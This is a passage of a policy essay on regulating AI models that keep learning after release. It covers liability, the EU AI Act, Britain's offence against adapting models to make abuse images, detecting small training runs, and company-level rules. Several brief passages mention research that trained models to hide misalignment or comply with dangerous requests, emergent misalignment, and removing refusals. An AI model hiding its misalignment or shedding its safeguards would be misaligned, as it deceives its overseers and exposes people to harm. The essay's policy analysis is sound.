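The software company could find the gap in an afternoon by testing the agent's version on a few thousand pairs of invented applications that differ only in signs of race. It also knows the insurance business and chose to sell a tool that learns. In its defence, its own retraining may not have introduced any bias, and the agent's client records may be confidential.

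The developer understands the model best and could have designed more durable safeguards. But its precautions worked when it released the model, and it may never have heard of the agent. If developers were financially liable for everything a model learned from any customer's use, they might not let models learn at all, or might sell learning models only to large companies that could share the cost.

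Finding the cause wouldn't settle who should pay. Suppose investigators repeat the updates on fresh copies of the developer's original model and find that the bias returns only when the software company's retraining is combined with the agent's corrections. The harm would not have happened without both, so a court that asks only whether each was necessary will blame both parties.

Another approach is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 500 agencies use the tool and each would spend $5,000 a year checking its own version, they would spend $2.5 million in total. If the software company could check all the versions for $200,000, it makes sense to hold the company liable first. The agent would still be liable for deliberately teaching the tool to discriminate or for ignoring a warning. This division works only while the company has access to each agency's version.

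The EU's AI Act would reach a similar result for some kinds of insurance. CERRE explains that a business that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the high-risk system, even without changing it technically. The original developer may then have to help it comply. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance, so the software company's duties would depend on what its customers insure.

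The people who know most about an advanced model now usually control what it can do, which Wilf-Townsend says makes AI labs an ideal target for regulation. Learning in use gives some of that control to people who can't test the model and may not know they are changing it. Wilf-Townsend concludes that it may become harder to hold developers liable for some outcomes. However, the developer of a hosted model still decides whether it learns, from which interactions, how quickly, and whether anyone can undo the result. The insurance agent teaches the model but doesn't control those settings. A law could hold the developer responsible for the settings without holding it responsible for everything users teach the model.

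### Three places where a model can learn

How far any of these parties can carry out its duties depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model learns | Who can see an update | Who can refuse it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers, one version per customer | Provider | Provider | Provider, if it keeps old versions |
| Customer's own servers | Customer, and the supplier if the contract allows | Customer | Customer, from its own backups |
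| Personal computer, open-weight model | User | User | User |

When models run on the provider's servers, a regulator can cover every customer with one order to the provider. The cost of keeping old versions depends on how the models learn. For a model with 70 billion weights, an adapter with 0.4% as many weights takes up about 560 megabytes. Keeping 90 daily versions for each of 10,000 customers would take about 500 terabytes, which a large provider could easily afford. Full copies of the model would take 250 times as much storage.

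The provider may still be unable or unwilling to use this power well. A law firm will probably forbid the provider's staff from reading its conversations, so only automatic filters could examine what the firm's version of the model learns. The provider also risks losing a customer whenever it refuses an update.

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own servers can change it without the supplier knowing. The supplier could ship software that loads only updates carrying its digital signature. This would stop careless changes, but a determined administrator might copy the weights and run them with different software. However, regulators can locate a hospital, identify its managers and revoke its licence. Inspectors already check its drug records, and they could check its model records too if the law specified which ones to keep.

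A person can retrain a downloaded model at home without anyone else knowing, and the model's developer cannot recall it. The authorities will probably learn of the change only if the person sells or publishes the model, uses it to harm someone, or comes under investigation for something else. Wilf-Townsend adds that the threat of a lawsuit may not deter people who are hard to find or cannot pay damages.

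Someone who wants a harmful model can choose the setting with the least supervision. The insurance agent, by contrast, uses whatever the software company sells. Supervising hosted models will therefore catch mostly accidents, which is useful because the people who cause them often cannot foresee them. To address deliberate harm, the law needs a rule that applies on personal computers as well.

### Rules that forbid a purpose

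Britain has such a rule for models that generate images of child sexual abuse. Making and possessing the images was already a crime, but owning a model tuned to produce them was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years. Other sections create matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

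A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This seems broad enough to cover a whole model, a small adapter or a file of instructions, so it avoids the gap in rules that apply only to changed weights. The amount of training doesn't matter, and someone who makes such a model at home commits the offence even if they never share it.

A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The defence doesn't cover making or adapting one, presumably because the maker has a use in mind. A website that stores users' files isn't liable if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Sites that share models therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but they don't have to examine every upload.

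The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on April 29, 2026, according to the government's page on the Act, but the offence was not yet in force in late August. Under the Act's commencement section, a government minister sets the starting date for England and Wales, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set their own.

The same Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether a model can produce illegal images, subject to conditions and fees. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that existing law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed. The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but ministers must make the regulations and authorise testers before anyone is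 protected. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, describes AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

A parallel offence in the same Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers tools, often called nudification tools, that create fake intimate images of people. It also applies to anyone who "makes or adapts a thing" for that use. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on enforcing it.

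The European Union took a broader approach when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate material made without the depicted person's consent. A provider may not release a system that is intended to generate either, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban allows authorised testing and shouldn't stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

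Deployers, meaning those who use a system, break the rule if they use it in order to make the prohibited material, but not if it produces some by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban does not seem to apply to them. National criminal law has to cover them, as Britain's new offence does.

Under the European ban, a provider's safeguards must also account for foreseeable ways around them, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". These would include clever prompts but probably not retraining a downloaded model. If the provider learns that people are getting around its safeguards, it must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. For an open-weight model, that might mean little more than fixing the next version.

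These purpose rules work well for abuse images because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to tune a model to make them, and an exemption can cover those who do. The evidence is also relatively clear, because the training images may themselves be illegal, sellers advertise what their models do, and police can recognise the output.

Hacking is harder because security companies train models to attack systems for good reasons. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it an offence to make or adapt a program or electronic data with the intention that someone use it to break into computers. The Act would probably cover a model tuned for that purpose, but a prosecutor would have to prove the intention, since the same training could produce a legitimate testing tool. A biologist accused of training a model for weapons could likewise say the aim was a vaccine. Prosecutors may be able to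 disprove such claims with messages, purchases or instructions, but often not with the model alone.

A purpose rule would not cover the insurance agent, who never intended to discriminate, or somebody who trains a model on bad car-maintenance advice without noticing the errors. The European test of foreseeable outcomes covers careless providers as well as malicious ones, but lawmakers would have trouble extending it to learned harms in general. Few people could have foreseen emergent misalignment before researchers described it in 2025. And if an outcome appears in one customer's version of a model, investigators may not be able to reproduce it, because that version may have learned something else by the time they arrive.

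### Can anyone detect a small training run?

Most ideas for verifying limits on training rely on the scale of the largest runs. A developer needs thousands of specialised processors in one place, plus enough electricity and cooling, and governments can track those processors from the factory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. A cluster just below that limit would take about 146 days to use 10²³ operations, the treaty's cap on post-training, but it could fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens in nine minutes.

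One proposed check has processors save a copy of the weights in use at random moments, for inspectors to examine later. If each processor does this once a month on average, or every 720 hours, a run of h processor-hours would leave about h/720 copies. A run at a third of 10²⁵ operations takes 1.9 million processor-hours and would leave about 2,600 copies, so it would be very hard to hide. The nine-minute job takes 2.4 processor-hours and has about a 0.3% chance of leaving one. To catch half of such jobs, each processor would have to save a copy roughly every three and a half hours, and inspectors would have to examine every copy.

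A cloud provider is better placed, because it knows who rented each processor and for how long. But at $3 an hour, the job would cost about $7, too little to stand out among ordinary bills. The amount of computing is little help in identifying training, because the same model uses as many operations to answer questions once it has processed about 30 million tokens. A provider could probably learn to recognise training by its pattern of computing over time, but that would show only that a customer was training something. To tell whether the run was harmful, the provider would have to read the data or test the resulting model, and both are difficult.

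Training at home leaves no such records. Suppose someone trains an adapter for a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens, using a gaming graphics card that manages 50 trillion operations a second. Adapter training takes about four operations per weight per token, so the time is

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ / (5 × 10¹³) = 6,400 seconds

or a little under two hours. A card that draws 350 watts would use about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, less than many dishwashers use in a cycle. No electricity company would notice, and a government that wanted to track the hardware would have to register millions of gaming computers.

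Police may do better by looking for the finished model. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous webpage with links to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Investigators can find a public page like this, and sellers need it to be visible to reach buyers.

Automatic searches of devices are less promising. British border officers can check a phone or laptop against a national database of known abuse images in about 15 seconds, but the scan misses images that aren't in the database. A list of known illegal models would have the same limitation, and anyone could change a model's digital fingerprint by altering a single weight. Search tools that tolerated small alterations would do better, but they would still miss newly made models.

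### What enforcement would cost

Monitoring all learning would be the most thorough way to enforce a rule, but Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise serious privacy concerns. A personal AI assistant may learn from medical worries, family arguments and messages to a lawyer. Detailed update logs would contain much of this information, which would also make them a target for thieves. On a personal computer, monitoring would require software that tracks what the owner does with private files.

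Constitutions may also limit such rules in some countries. In October 2026, a US appeals court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the private possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real person. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow and says that British law has no real counterpart to the constitutional rules behind it. The judge seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents. The case concerned images, but someone charged in the United States with merely possessing a model that can make them might try the same argument. That argument would be weaker if the model had been trained on pictures of real children.

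Testing would take up a larger share of a small company's income. Suppose a rule requires 3,000 trials of each new version, and running and judging each trial costs five cents. A company that releases a version every day would spend about $55,000 a year, regardless of how many customers it had. A large provider could easily afford that, while a company of five people might stop updating its product. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does for some of its duties, but a company doesn't need a large income to remove a model's refusals.

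A ban on teaching models harmful tendencies would also stop research that depends on doing so, unless it included an exemption. Much of what anyone knows about harmful learning comes from people who trained models to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues made models that hid their misalignment, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests before deciding whether to release it. The legal obstacles Hanson describes show that laws can stop such work in practice. Authorisation would help established laboratories and charities more than a student working on a gaming computer, who might be unable to pay the fee or meet the conditions.

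A law that allowed learning only on providers' servers would be the easiest to supervise, but it would also give a few companies the most power. Those providers would decide what everybody else's models could learn, and would see much of their customers' business. Cursor, which built Composer on an open-weight model and competes with the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, might have to ask a competitor for permission to train. A mistake in one provider's filter would also affect all its customers at once.

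Strict rules that apply only to hosted models could reduce oversight by sending customers to open-weight models that nobody supervises. Wilf-Townsend notes that regulation will have to adapt to where learning takes place and will also help determine it. A legislature that wants hosted providers to catch accidents therefore has to limit inspection and delay enough that honest customers keep using their services.

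### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these problems arise from regulating individual models. Wilf-Townsend describes growing support for "entity-based" regulation, which instead covers AI developers and their general policies and practices. A regulator might ask whether a company has a competent safety team, secures its weights, investigates incidents and acts on the results, without having to decide when one model becomes another.

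Regulating the company instead of each model has advantages when models change. There are far fewer leading AI companies than versions of their models, and a company still exists after it has replaced the version that caused a complaint. The rule wouldn't need a compute threshold, which matters now that Anthropic has trained frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It could also cover changes to weights, stored notes and tools together, so an inspector could examine how the company approves them instead of arguing about which ones count as learning.

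Wilf-Townsend thinks that continual learning could weaken this approach too, although there are other good reasons to support it. A company may follow excellent practices during development, but its model may change in important ways later and somewhere else. The insurance developer could pass every inspection while the tool was learning to reject Black applicants. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers have no role in what happens after someone downloads them.

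Regulators could respond by extending the rule to more companies, such as the software company or the insurance agency. But organisations further along the chain have less expertise, and a rule meant for a dozen laboratories could end up applying to every business that lets an assistant keep notes. The rule would then need lighter duties for most of them and some way to identify the few that had made important changes. A compute threshold could identify large training runs, but it would miss the insurance agent.

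Company-level rules therefore work best for companies that keep control of the learning after release. In the insurance example, a regulator could require the software company to test every agency's version on a schedule, keep earlier versions and restore one when a test fails. An inspector could check the company's records of this work without examining 500 models. If an agency moved the tool to its own servers and let it keep learning there, the software company's records would not cover what the tool learned after the move.
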